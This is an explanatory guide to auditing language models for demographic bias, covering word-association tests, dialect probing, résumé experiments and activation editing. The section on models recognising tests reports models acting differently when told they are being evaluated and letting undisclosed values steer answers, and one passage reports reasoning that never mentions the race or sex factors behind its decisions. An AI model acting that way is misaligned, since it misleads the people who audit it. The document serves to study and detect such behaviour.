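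Training helps explain this. Developers train most chatbots on human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. A rater can easily mark down an insult to a named group, but a rater who reads one answer can't see that the model would have suggested a better job to someone writing in another dialect. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, add that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects alike.

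One study compared GPT-3, which had no feedback training, with its successor GPT-3.5, which did. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives most strongly linked with African Americans rose from 0.2 in GPT-3 to 1.0 in GPT-3.5. When the prompts contained only text in African American English, with no mention of race, the favourability barely changed, from −1.1 to −1.0.

### Turning a psychological test into a prompt

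Psychologists had a similar problem measuring bias that people do not express openly. Their best-known indirect method is the Implicit Association Test, introduced in 1998. People sort words as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. In one round "men" and "career" share a key, and in another "women" and "career" do. Someone who is faster in the first round is said to have an implicit association between men and careers.

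Researchers still disagree about what the test measures. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, contrast the traditional view that it detects unconscious attitudes with a newer view that it detects associations people learn from how often things occur together.

Bai and colleagues adapted the test by replacing reaction times with choices. Their prompt lists words in random order, half about careers and half about family, and asks the model to write either "Ben" or "Julia" after each one. The score is

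share of career words given to Ben + share of family words given to Julia − 1

If Ben gets 3 of 7 career words and Julia gets 5 of 7 family words, the score is 3/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.14. A score of 1 means every choice fits the stereotype, 0 means no association, and −1 means every choice goes against it. The score here is positive even though Julia gets more career words than Ben (four against three), because she gets an even larger share of the family words.

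The formula printed in the paper differs slightly from its worked example. The formula divides by the number of words each name received, which would give 0.16 here and no score if one name received every word. Auditors should state which version they used.

In spring 2024 the researchers tested eight models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and four smaller ones based on Llama. The tests covered 21 stereotypes: nine about race, four about gender, three about religion and five about health, which included age and disability. Across the models, the researchers found bias on all but two of the stereotypes, those about Asian and Hispanic names. On sexual orientation, the bias favoured gay people. Larger models tended to have higher bias scores. In one run, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black".

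### The companion decision test

Word lists matter mainly if they help predict decisions, so Bai and colleagues built a second test from the same stereotypes. In one case, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then chose one to lead a workshop on weddings and the other to lead one on management. It tended to give management to Ben, although it overwhelmingly disagrees with statements such as "women are bad at managing people". Across the eight models, 19 of the 21 stereotypes again showed a bias, but it was weaker than in the word test. The models refused about a fifth of these questions and none of the word lists. GPT-4 was also less biased when it considered one person at a time instead of choosing between two.

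The researchers had GPT-4 do both tests in a single prompt to link them. Each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a decision against the marginalised group by about 2.68. If the chance of such a decision were 50% at a score of 0, it would be about 55% at 0.2 and 73% at 1.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. GPT-4 generated its decision from text that included the word list it had just written, so the list itself could have influenced the choice. The researchers also acknowledge that the decision task mirrors the word test, which may limit how far its results apply to realistic decisions.

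### When "black" is a colour

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, compared Llama 3 70B before and after the training that makes a model helpful and inoffensive. Asked directly whether "black" was related to things such as guilt or weapons, the model gave biased answers 50% of the time before this training and 8% after it. But when the model had to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet", the share of stereotypical answers rose from 64% before the training to 91% after it. An unbiased model would score 50% on this pairing test.

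The researchers think the trained model treats "black" in a word list as a colour, so nothing activates the caution it learned about race. To test this, they took the values that a smaller version of the model computed for "black" and "white" in a phrase clearly about race, and inserted them while it processed the word lists. Stereotypical answers fell from 97% to 71%.

A less worrying reading of the same result is that the model takes "black" to mean a colour, in which case its choices may reflect the colour's gloomy associations more than anything about Black people. When Sun and colleagues used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the trained model scored 38.5%, which leans against the stereotype. Bai and colleagues also found that the strongest racial associations involved the word "black" and that African names produced weaker ones. Auditors should therefore repeat the test with names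 or with phrases such as "Black people" before reporting a result for the bare words "black" and "white" as racial bias.

### Reasoning before the answer

*Could you be wrong* (2025) points out that researchers call these biases implicit partly because the prompt asks for nothing beyond the word pairs. To see whether reasoning first would change the result, Apsel and Jones repeated the word test on the 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias, running each one 50 times with and without it:

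| Model | Mean score without reasoning | Mean score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1 (without), o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result best isolates the effect of reasoning, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. The OpenAI row compares two models, which may also differ in other ways. Llama had no reasoning setting, so the researchers prompted it to think step by step.

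Reasoning had the largest effect on the stereotype linking Black people with guilt, followed by the one linking men with careers. It had almost no effect on stereotypes about skin tone and body weight, where words such as "dark" and "thin" have many other uses.

Apsel and Jones then tested words unrelated to social groups. "Cause" and "restore" are neutral, but people mostly write about causing damage and restoring health, and the models linked "cause" with bad words and "restore" with good ones. Reasoning did not significantly change these scores in any model, so it does not seem to weaken word associations in general. It may instead apply values that a model learned in training, which would affect stereotypes but not verbs. The researchers caution that a reasoning model might do better on this task while the bias persists elsewhere.

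Reasoning does not always reduce bias in these tests. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran medical versions of the test on ten models in mid-2025. They compared two of these, both DeepSeek models, to assess the effect of reasoning and found no significant reduction in bias. An auditor should use the same reasoning setting as the real system.

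### The same message in two dialects

Word tests still name the groups or use people's names. Matched-guise probing leaves both out. Sociolinguists developed the original technique for people, who listened to recordings in two languages or dialects and judged the speakers. Hofmann and colleagues adapted it to text. One version of a message might begin "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and the other "I am so happy". The model then completes a sentence such as "a person who says this tends to be", and the auditor compares the probabilities of words such as "lazy" and "intelligent":

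association of a word with the dialect = average of log [P(word | dialect version) / P(word | standard version)]

If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after the dialect version and 1% after the standard one, the natural log of the ratio is about 0.7. A value of zero means the dialect made no difference to the word's probability.

The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard English translation. They also used unpaired tweets in each dialect, because speakers of different dialects often talk about different things. They tested 12 versions of five models, the newest being GPT-4. The models matched African American English speakers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's message was the only evidence, the models convicted 69% of African American English speakers and 62% of standard English speakers. In murder cases,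 they chose the death penalty 28% of the time for African American English speakers and 23% for standard English speakers. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and text with artificial errors, and concluded that a general penalty for nonstandard writing could not explain the stereotypes.

The method is now more useful than the specific figures, because all of those models are old and a tweet should not be used to decide a murder case in practice.

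### Comparing texts and naming dialects

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) gave the same 2,019 pairs of tweets to Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and an OpenAI model they list as GPT-4.0-mini. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as politeness and laziness. The researchers measured the gap by dividing the average difference within pairs by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, a value of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

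When the models rated tweets separately, they rated the standard English versions higher on nearly every trait, usually by a small or moderate amount. The gap for being articulate was 0.59 to 0.69. When the models were shown both versions together, most gaps grew, and DeepSeek-V3's grew by 52% on average. This matters for any system that ranks applicants against each other. However, the paired tweets had the same meaning, so the models had little except dialect to base different ratings on. Dialect could matter less with real applicants, who also differ in what they say. The prompts also asked about the tweet, not its author, so a low rating for sophistication is partly a judgement of informal writing.

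Naming the dialects made the side-by-side gaps even larger for DeepSeek-V3 and the OpenAI model. Kondapally and colleagues (2026) present this as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues (2024), whose models described African Americans more favorably when the prompt named them. The results conflict less than this suggests, partly because the earlier study named a racial group and showed the model no text, while the later one named a dialect and kept the text. Naming the dialect also reduced the gap for Llama and DeepSeek-V3 when the models rated tweets separately.

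Hofmann had already helped to find the same pattern in German. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, on seven dialects such as Bavarian. They described two writers either by showing a Wikipedia text in dialect beside its standard German translation, or by stating only which variety each one writes. The models then chose, for example, which writer to send to a recruiter for psychiatrists and which to one for farmworkers. Of 60 comparisons between showing and naming, 52 differed significantly, and naming the dialect produced the stronger bias in 88% of those. One plausible reason is that developers train models to be careful about race and sex, but seldom about German dialects.

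Even without the label, more than 95% of GPT-5 Mini's choices about education fitted the stereotype that dialect speakers are uneducated. To check whether the models were only reacting to odd spelling, Bui and colleagues scrambled about half the words in the standard texts. In the word association test, real dialect produced more bias than the scrambled text on every trait except friendliness, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

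Forced choices like these can exaggerate a preference. A model that always gives its most probable answer will choose the same writer every time, whether the probability of that choice is 51% or 99%. An auditor should also let the model rate each writer separately, or choose neither.

### Stating an identity or sounding like it

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B to complete 2,219 sentences on sensitive topics. Some requests stated that the user was Black, White or Singaporean. Others stated no identity but were written in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English.

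Gemma more often failed to complete the sentence for users who said they were Black than for those who said they were White. This gap almost disappeared when the request used dialect instead of an explicit statement of identity. Qwen never refused anyone. The researchers suspect that safety training makes models react to explicit words about identity, but nearly all of Gemma's failures were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, and few cited a policy. Answers to requests in dialect were slightly more negative in tone than answers to requests in standard English, by 0.006 for African American English and 0.016 for Singaporean English on a scale from 0 to 1.

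The comparison is confounded because the prompts that stated an identity also gave the user's sex and job, which the dialect prompts left out. The researchers also wrote the dialect lines with help from a language model, not from native speakers, and used only one line per dialect, so the size of the effects may depend on those particular lines.

### Whether association scores predict decisions

A common objection to word tests is that they measure the statistics of language. A model trained on billions of sentences will learn that "nurse" appears near "she" more often than near "he", and it can use this in a word list without rejecting a male nurse. Apsel and Jones cite studies in which simple programs that only track which words occur together reproduced the associations found in people. Their own result for "cause" and "restore" also shows that the test detects associations unrelated to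 prejudice.

An association that comes from word statistics can still affect decisions, so auditors need to know whether the scores predict them. Bai and colleagues found that they did for GPT-4. Jia and colleagues found the same in medical scenarios, where stronger associations went with more stereotypical choices (p < 0.001). But some of their decision tasks closely resembled the word test itself. One asked which of two patients, one Black and one White, was more likely to be described as "adherent" and which as "resistant".

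In studies that test more distinct decisions, a model's word associations predict its choices less consistently. Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, found that seven models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, mostly linked "transgender" with negative words and "cisgender" (not transgender) with positive ones. The models then allocated medical appointments between a transgender and a cisgender patient, with each pair shown in both orders. Most models favoured cisgender patients for gynaecology, but the OpenAI and Gemini models favoured transgender patients for HIV tests and mental health appointments, so negative associations did not always lead to worse treatment. Giving both patients equally urgent symptoms reduced these gaps but did not remove them.

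The German study contains a similar mismatch. Germans tend to think of dialect speakers as friendly. In the word test, most of the significant results linked dialect speakers with unfriendliness, but in the decision test the same models treated them as the friendlier colleagues.

Stereotypes may well explain the appointment decisions, since the models seem to associate transgender people with particular illnesses. But an auditor can't tell from a score for good and bad words which service a model will steer a patient towards. Word tests take little effort and are useful for choosing what to examine next. If a model links older people with incompetence, the auditor should send it matched applications from older and younger people for the actual job, and base any finding of hiring bias on the model's decisions about those applications.

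## Checking whether test results hold in real use

Matched applications can still give a misleading result if the test differs from the system's real work. An employer's prompt might include a page about the company and a limit on the number of interviews, while the auditor's has two lines of instructions. The model might also recognise the auditor's request as a test and answer more carefully. A model that scores two applicants equally might still treat them differently when it works as an agent, carrying out a task in several steps, such as searching a database, choosing whom to contact and writing the messages.

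### Adding the details of a real job

In earlier research, telling a model not to discriminate nearly eliminated race and sex gaps in its decisions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether this still worked with more realistic prompts. They took 111 real résumés from IT workers, changed the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, and the main results average over all four. One instruction told models neither to favour nor to penalise historically disadvantaged groups.

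With simple prompts, the instructions kept the racial gap in interview rates to about 2 percentage points or less in four open-weight models: Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 2 27B and two sizes of Gemma 3. When the prompts also included the company's name, the job's locations and a description of the company's culture from Meta's careers page, Mistral's gap rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had also shown almost no gap with simple prompts, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

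Asking the commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the decision removed the gap. It returned when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in the top 10%. This test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Sonnet 4, because Sonnet 4 rejected nearly everyone. Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points, or 15 with one anti-bias instruction.

Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The gaps by sex were generally smaller. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir had the same effect as Meta's. Meta's text included phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, but the gaps stayed about the same size when the researchers deleted those phrases.

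The realistic prompts also made the models more selective, which may explain part of the result. Mistral recommended interviews for 87% of candidates with the simple prompt but only 40% with the realistic one. A model that recommends nearly everyone can't favor one group by much, so the added details may have exposed an existing preference. Either way, an auditor should test a system at roughly the selection rate the employer uses.

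Even the realistic prompts had no detailed job description, and all of these models are now old. Later findings are mixed. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that five models favoured women in Japanese-language hiring prompts, even when told to disregard names and gender, but Vohra and Ravikiran detected no effect of names. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) observes that most such studies use one fixed prompt and swap a first name, and that their findings conflict. Realistic prompts may not always produce bias, but finding no bias with a simple prompt is weak evidence that a complicated one will produce none.

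The best starting point is therefore the employer's actual prompt. If it produces a gap, the auditor can remove the company description, the selection limit and the request for reasoning, both one at a time and in combination, because the effect of each depends on the others.

### A college affiliation and silent reasoning

Karvonen and Marks also removed the names and added a line to each résumé listing the candidate as a member of a college's alumni technology network. The colleges were Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly White. Howard and Georgetown are both in Washington, D.C., Morehouse and Emory are both in Atlanta, and the two colleges in each city have broadly similar academic standing. The open-weight models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, so hiding names alone would not have prevented the bias.

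The models' explanations did not reveal the bias either. In conditions where the gap was statistically significant, the researchers searched the written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, but found no mention of race or sex as a reason. They also tested Claude Sonnet 4 with its trained reasoning switched on, in a setting where it chose to interview Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision differed between versions of the same résumé for 63 résumés, and its reasoning never acknowledged race or sex.

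In one of these pairs, the model's reasoning cited the same engineering degree, long experience, military background and unpolished formatting for both candidates. The model rated Tamika Williams's skills as transferable and recommended an interview, but rated Todd Baker as possibly not in the top tier. Random variation could have caused the difference in this pair, so the lack of an explanation in the reasoning proves little on its own. But chance cannot easily account for the overall gap, which the reasoning also doesn't explain.

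Asking a model for its reasons does not reliably reduce bias. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés containing subtle cultural markers and found that asking for a rationale tended to increase bias, though the effect varied between models.

### Editing a model's activations

White-box access allowed Karvonen and Marks to investigate the cause. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer turns every token into a list of numbers called activations. If the average activations differ between prompts about Black people and prompts about White people, the difference between the two averages defines a direction. The researchers used it as follows:

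1. Run the model on invented scenarios that differ in the person's race, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₁ and r₂.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its usual spread, and scale the result to a length of 1. This is the direction u.
3. Calculate how far each average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b = ½(r₁·u + r₂·u).
4. While the model reads a résumé, move each activation v to that midpoint:

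v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Suppose an activation is just two numbers, (5, 5), the direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the midpoint is 4. The activation lies at 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7 along the direction, which is 3 past the midpoint. Subtracting 3 × (0.6, 0.8) gives (3.2, 2.6), which lies at 4. The part of the activation at right angles to the direction stays the same.

The researchers first tried setting the position along each direction to zero, but this damaged the Gemma 3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers. They then moved activations to the midpoint along the race and sex directions at once, at every layer and token. This method, called affine concept editing, did less damage and cut the gaps to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 points in all.

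This is better evidence about the cause than finding the direction alone, because a model might encode a candidate's race without using it. When the researchers left the prompt unchanged and altered the information along two directions, the gap almost disappeared, so that information contributed to the gap. The edit also reduced the college gap, although the directions came from invented scenarios that never mentioned those colleges. This suggests the models were responding at least partly to the race a college implied, and not only to its prestige.

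The explanation is still incomplete. The direction for race may also carry whatever else the scenarios associated with race, such as social class. Editing every layer also does not locate the step at which race affected the decision. And the edit changed more than the gap:

| Model | Interview rate, simple prompt | Interview rate, realistic prompt | Realistic prompt after the edit | Change in general knowledge score |
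|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 86.9% | 39.7% | 32.9% | −0.1 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 95.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% | −0.5 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.8% | 83.1% | 86.7% | −1.1 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.6% | 53.5% | 67.0% | −3.7 points |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates with the realistic prompt mainly to the correction of bias. That explanation seems insufficient for Gemma 3 12B, whose rate rose by 13.5 points. If two equally large groups differ by 12 points, moving both to the same rate somewhere between them changes the average by at most 6 points. The edit probably affected the model's judgement in other ways too. It would be useful to check whether moving the activations by similar amounts along random directions also shrinks the gap.

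The method needs access to the model's internals, so the researchers tried it only on these four open-weight models. They also explored whether signs of race and sex inside a model could predict bias before it appeared in decisions. They found a suggestive correlation, but had too few models and too many possible analyses to draw a firm conclusion.

### When a model recognises a test

Models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored the answers with AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation. Random guessing scores 0.5. The models' scores ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus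 4.6). Within each commercial family, the newest model scored highest.

Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit, because asking a model whether it is being tested may prompt a judgment it would not otherwise make. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) avoids the question by training a simple classifier on the model's activations. The classifier separated evaluation prompts from ordinary ones in all six models tested, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But activations can contain this information without it affecting the model's behavior.

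To see whether believing in a test changes behaviour, an experimenter can tell the model that it is in one. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, did this as part of a study that found models' values influencing their answers, often without disclosure. They asked for estimates of obscure quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet: an estimate above a threshold would send money to a good cause, and one below it to a bad cause. Half the prompts reversed the causes. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet should land on the good side half the time. The bias score was

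bias = 2 × (share of estimates on the good side − 0.5)

A model that lands on the good side 90% of the time scores 0.8, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers reran the experiment on some of the models with an opening sentence saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. Bias fell in almost all of them. It nearly vanished in Claude Opus 4.7 and became negative in Gemini 3.1 Pro, which landed on the bad side more often than the good one.

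Betley and colleagues conclude that suspicion of a test probably did not cause the original bias, because if models had already suspected one, the note would have changed nothing. For auditors, the result raises the concern that an obvious test could hide bias that appears in ordinary use. The experiment is only indirect evidence of this for hiring or lending, because it measured a preference about donations, not a difference between groups of people. The note may also have worked as a hint to behave well, not just as information.

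An auditor can repeat the matched-résumé experiment, adding the note to a random half of the pairs. A smaller gap with the note would suggest that the system shows less bias when it treats the input as a test. An unchanged gap would be only slightly reassuring, because the system may have treated both halves as tests.

Test-like prompts can also change results even if the model doesn't recognize that it is being tested. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) argues that common bias tests differ from the other text in a model's training data, and that this difference alone could explain why measured gender bias shifts when a prompt looks like a test. Under either explanation, the remedy is to use prompts from real use.

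### Agents and conversations

*AgentFairBench* tests whether asking a model to work more like an agent changes its bias. The researchers used invented profiles for hiring, lending and medical triage, with names suggesting White, Black or Hispanic men and women. In different conditions, the model decided directly, reasoned first, simulated a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or had the option to request one more piece of information. In June and August 2026, the researchers collected 7,909 decisions from Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable models and from Llama 3.1 8B.

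Of 34 combinations of model, task and condition, four showed a statistically significant difference between groups after correction for multiple tests. All four were in hiring, and in each the lowest scores went to names suggesting White men. The gap between the highest and lowest groups was only 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. Karvonen and Marks found a difference in the same direction, but two further results here narrowly missed significance, with White men scoring lowest in one and Black men in the other.

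Gaps did not grow steadily as the conditions became more agent-like. This is weak evidence about real agents, because every decision was a single request and no tools ran. A recruiting agent might run different searches for two candidates, or a search engine might return different results for their names, and this design would not detect either difference.

The researchers also corrected a mistake in their early draft, which had reported a disparity about 2.4 times the models' random variation. They had compared the range across six groups with the difference between two repeated runs. Even without bias, the range of six random scores is on average about 2.25 times the difference between two, so the mismatched comparison accounted for almost all of the reported disparity. An auditor who reports a range across six groups should compare it with the range that random variation alone would produce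 across six groups.

Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* that question-and-answer tests are a poor guide to behaviour. They gave 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two standard fairness tests in 22 formats, running each format five times. The formats differed only in how they listed the options and whether the answer came before or after the reasoning. For a typical model and topic, format explained between 55% and 90% of the variation in scores, depending on the measure.

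Format can change an audit's conclusion about whether a model is biased. On physical appearance, GLM 4.7 Flash's bias score ranged from 0.122 to −0.002 across formats, on a scale from −1 to 1. Tang and colleagues give this as an example of format reversing the direction of bias, but −0.002 is practically zero, so the format made a bias appear or disappear more than it reversed one.

As an alternative, they had two copies of the same model discuss a question and recorded how often each adopted the other's answer after a disagreement. In some conversations, the prompt gave one copy an identity, such as a Black physician. The researchers generated 8 million conversations with eight open-weight models and focused on patterns that were significant on all three of their question sets. Six combinations of model and attribute met that standard when the copy played a person. In all six, copies playing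 Black, older or female people switched answers less often than those playing White, young or male people. GLM 4.7 Flash also adopted the other copy's answer more often when that copy was described as Black or female.

These patterns repeated across question sets, which makes them more credible than a single score. But the researchers used only one prompt format in this part of the study, so they did not show that the patterns hold in other formats. The test setup, in which two chatbots debate a question, also differs from real use, such as a loan officer using a chatbot at work.

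### What queries, logs and internals can establish

An auditor with only black-box access pays for every query. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses fewer queries. The method sends a small sample of texts to the system, then trains two small stand-in models that both roughly match the answers so far. One is trained to give the largest possible gap between groups, and the other the smallest. The next queries are the texts on which the two models disagree most. As answers accumulate, the two estimates of the gap usually move closer together.

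The researchers measured gaps between groups in AUROC, which here means how reliably a system ranks the right texts above the wrong ones. They first audited a hate-speech classifier they had deliberately made biased. The method needed 144 queries on average to come within 0.02 of the true gap, compared with 5,956 for ordinary sampling balanced across groups. When GPT-4.1 mini guessed people's occupations from biographies, the method needed 340 queries, compared with 1,748 for ordinary balanced sampling.

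The reduction in queries depends on the precision required. With an acceptable error of 0.05, the biography audit needed 148 queries instead of 212. The true gaps in that audit were about 0.02 to 0.045, so even an error of 0.02 could be as large as the gap. The method also needs considerable computing power and a large set of texts with known groups and correct answers. Hartmann and colleagues caution that each result applies to only one measure, one dataset and one point in time, and that a company could choose to audit only the measures on which it does well.

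Using fewer queries makes an audit cheaper, but it does not change the kind of conclusion that queries can support:

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Whether changing an attribute changes the outputs, for the prompts tested | How many real people this affects, and whether real prompts produce the same gap |
| Logs | Which prompts, settings and versions the organisation used, and how outcomes differed if group labels are available | What caused the difference |
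| Internals | Whether particular information inside the model contributes to a gap | How large the gap is in use, and exactly what the edited information represents |

An organisation might also show an auditor a system unlike the one it deploys, in which case the findings may not apply to real users.

Logs and queries are most useful together, because an auditor can then run a paired test on several hundred logged requests, using the same model and settings. Suppose the logs show that women's interview rate is 8 percentage points lower than men's, but swapping names in the logged requests changes the rate by less than 1 point. The names then explain little of the gap, and the auditor should look at proxies such as employment breaks, or at real differences in qualifications. If the swap produces most of the gap and the auditor also has access to the model's internals, they can edit the direction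 that represents sex to test whether the model's information about sex is responsible.

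## Skills, planning and reporting

Few people can run paired tests, analyse an employer's logs and edit a model's activations without help. When a team lacks one of the skills an audit needs, it tends to make a predictable mistake:

| Skill | Mistake without it | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | Comparing only graduates of the same college when the model favours colleges that few Black applicants attended | Basics in weeks; a specialist for any test that needs a causal model |
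| Experimental design | Deleting an achievement from a résumé along with the signal of sex | Weeks, plus a pilot |
| Statistics for small groups | Treating 20 runs of 50 résumés as 1,000 independent cases | Specialist |
| Software and model evaluation | Testing a different prompt or model version from the one in use | Weeks, for a programmer |
| Interpretability | Assuming that a model uses an applicant's race because its activations encode it | Specialist |
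| Discrimination law | Reporting a low impact ratio as proof of illegal discrimination | Specialist |
| Knowledge of the field | Overlooking a reputation that deters women from applying | Someone who has worked in the field |
| Interviewing affected people | Leaving out the group or harm that worries applicants most | Basics in weeks; an experienced interviewer for sensitive topics |

The times are rough estimates. Head and Metaxa cover the design of an AI audit in a single graduate lecture. After choosing what to audit, students have to decide whether to test once or repeatedly, how to collect, label and analyse data, and whom to tell about the results. A programmer could probably learn to make these choices and run a simple paired test within a few weeks. Small-group statistics and interpretability take much longer to learn, and a beginner's mistakes in them are hard for colleagues to notice.

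Knowledge of the field is easy to undervalue. In *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand*, Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders imagine a company with a reputation for not hiring women, so only strong women apply. The company deliberately keeps its acceptance rates equal for both sexes. A model trained on these decisions learns a higher standard for women but selects men and women at the same rate. An auditor who compares only outcomes will miss this bias, but a recruiter who knows the company might ask who is not applying. Two of the three researchers work for a firm that sells broader audits, but the example is still sound.

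Auditors also need negotiating skills. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) summarises interviews in which auditors of New York hiring tools described serious difficulty getting the data they needed.

### A plan for one audit

Suppose a retailer uses a language model to screen résumés for two jobs, store manager and warehouse worker, and the model recommends about 30% of applicants. An outside team has 12 weeks to audit the model.

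The main question is whether the model treats the same applicant differently when the résumé suggests a White woman, a Black man or a Black woman instead of a White man. With two jobs, that makes six comparisons. A second question is whether last year's recommendation rates differed between these groups in each job.

The team needs the real prompt, the model version and settings, a way to send requests, and last year's applications with the decisions and applicants' self-reported groups. Before it starts, it should get a written agreement that it may publish. A vendor that will not share the model's weights may still let auditors run any test they like through an interface, an arrangement that Gerchick and colleagues recommend considering.

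For the paired test, the engineer makes four versions of each résumé, using several names per group, and adds a paraphrase as a baseline (see "Running a paired test and separating bias from noise"). The statistician analyses the logs separately for each job.

The sample size depends on the smallest gap that matters. The team chooses 3 percentage points, which would mean 27 recommendations per 100 applicants instead of 30. If d is that gap and q is the share of pairs in which the decision differs, the number of résumés needed is about

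n = (z₁√q + z₂√(q − d²))² / d²

Here z₁ depends on the significance threshold and z₂ on the statistical power. For a threshold of 0.05 and 80% power, they are 1.96 and 0.84. If decisions differ in 9% of pairs, one comparison needs about 780 résumés. Dividing the threshold by six raises z₁ to 2.64 and the sample to about 1,200 résumés per job. If decisions differ in 18% of pairs instead, each job needs about 2,400.

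The main run takes 36,000 requests, with 1,200 résumés per job, five versions of each résumé and three repeats of each version. Averaging the three repeats reduces noise, so 1,200 is a cautious figure.

The written analysis plan lists the six comparisons, the statistical test, the correction for multiple tests and how the team will treat refusals or garbled answers. Under the plan, the team will call a gap negligible only if an equivalence test puts it within 3 points of zero. Before the main run, the team dates the plan and gives a copy to someone outside the project. This guards against what Gerchick and colleagues, citing earlier research, call "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or models that give the most flattering result. The team can still explore the data afterwards, provided the report labels those results exploratory.

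A pilot on 100 résumés per job tests whether the prompts work and gives a rough first estimate of q. The main run does not reuse these résumés. If 9 of 100 pairs differ, q could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 16%, so the team should plan for a value near the top of that range if it has enough résumés.

| Weeks | Work | Who | When to stop or widen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Agree access and publication; interview about 15 applicants and recruiters | Lead, lawyer, interviewer | Stop if the retailer withholds the real prompt or demands a veto. Add age if applicants raise it |
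| 3–4 | Draft the plan, prepare résumés, run the pilot | Lead, engineer, recruiter | Redesign if the model recommends nearly everyone or nobody |
| 5 | Settle the sample size and fix the plan | Lead, statistician | Drop one job if there are too few résumés for both |
| 6–7 | Main run; comparison of last year's outcomes | Engineer, statistician | Restart if the vendor changes the model |
| 8–9 | Reanalyse the raw outputs and rerun 100 résumés | Outside analyst | Hold the report until any disagreement has an explanation |
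| 10–12 | Write the report and invite the retailer's reply | Lead, lawyer | Widen if the logs show a gap that the names do not explain |

The lead and the engineer would work nearly full time, the statistician perhaps two days a week, and the lawyer and recruiter a few days each. If the audit widens in the last stage, the team would next test proxies such as employment gaps, under a new plan and with fresh résumés. If the main run suggests that the model is rejecting almost everyone in one group, the team should tell the retailer immediately instead of waiting for week 12.

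### What a report must contain

A reader can judge an audit only if its report answers these questions:

- Which system, version and settings did the auditor test, for which job, and on what dates?
- What went into the system? The report should include the prompts, the exact edits, and whether the applications were real or invented.
- How many people were in each subgroup, and how many had no recorded group?
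- How large is each gap, what are the two underlying rates, and what is the confidence interval?
- Which comparisons did the plan list, and does the report give every result, including the null ones?
- Which attributes, jobs and forms of hidden bias did the auditor leave out?
- Who paid, who could change the findings, and does the auditor do other work for the vendor or employer?
- Who at the organisation has to act on the results, and what have they changed?

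Published audits often omit basic information. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits that employers and vendors had published under New York City's law by early November 2024. They could not find the job the tool was used for in 62% of the audits, or the date it was first used in 86%, although the law requires that date. More than half (54%) contained an impact ratio above 1, which should be impossible when each group is compared with the one selected at the highest rate. About 16% used test data instead of records from real use. One used scores from a random number generator rather than from the tool.

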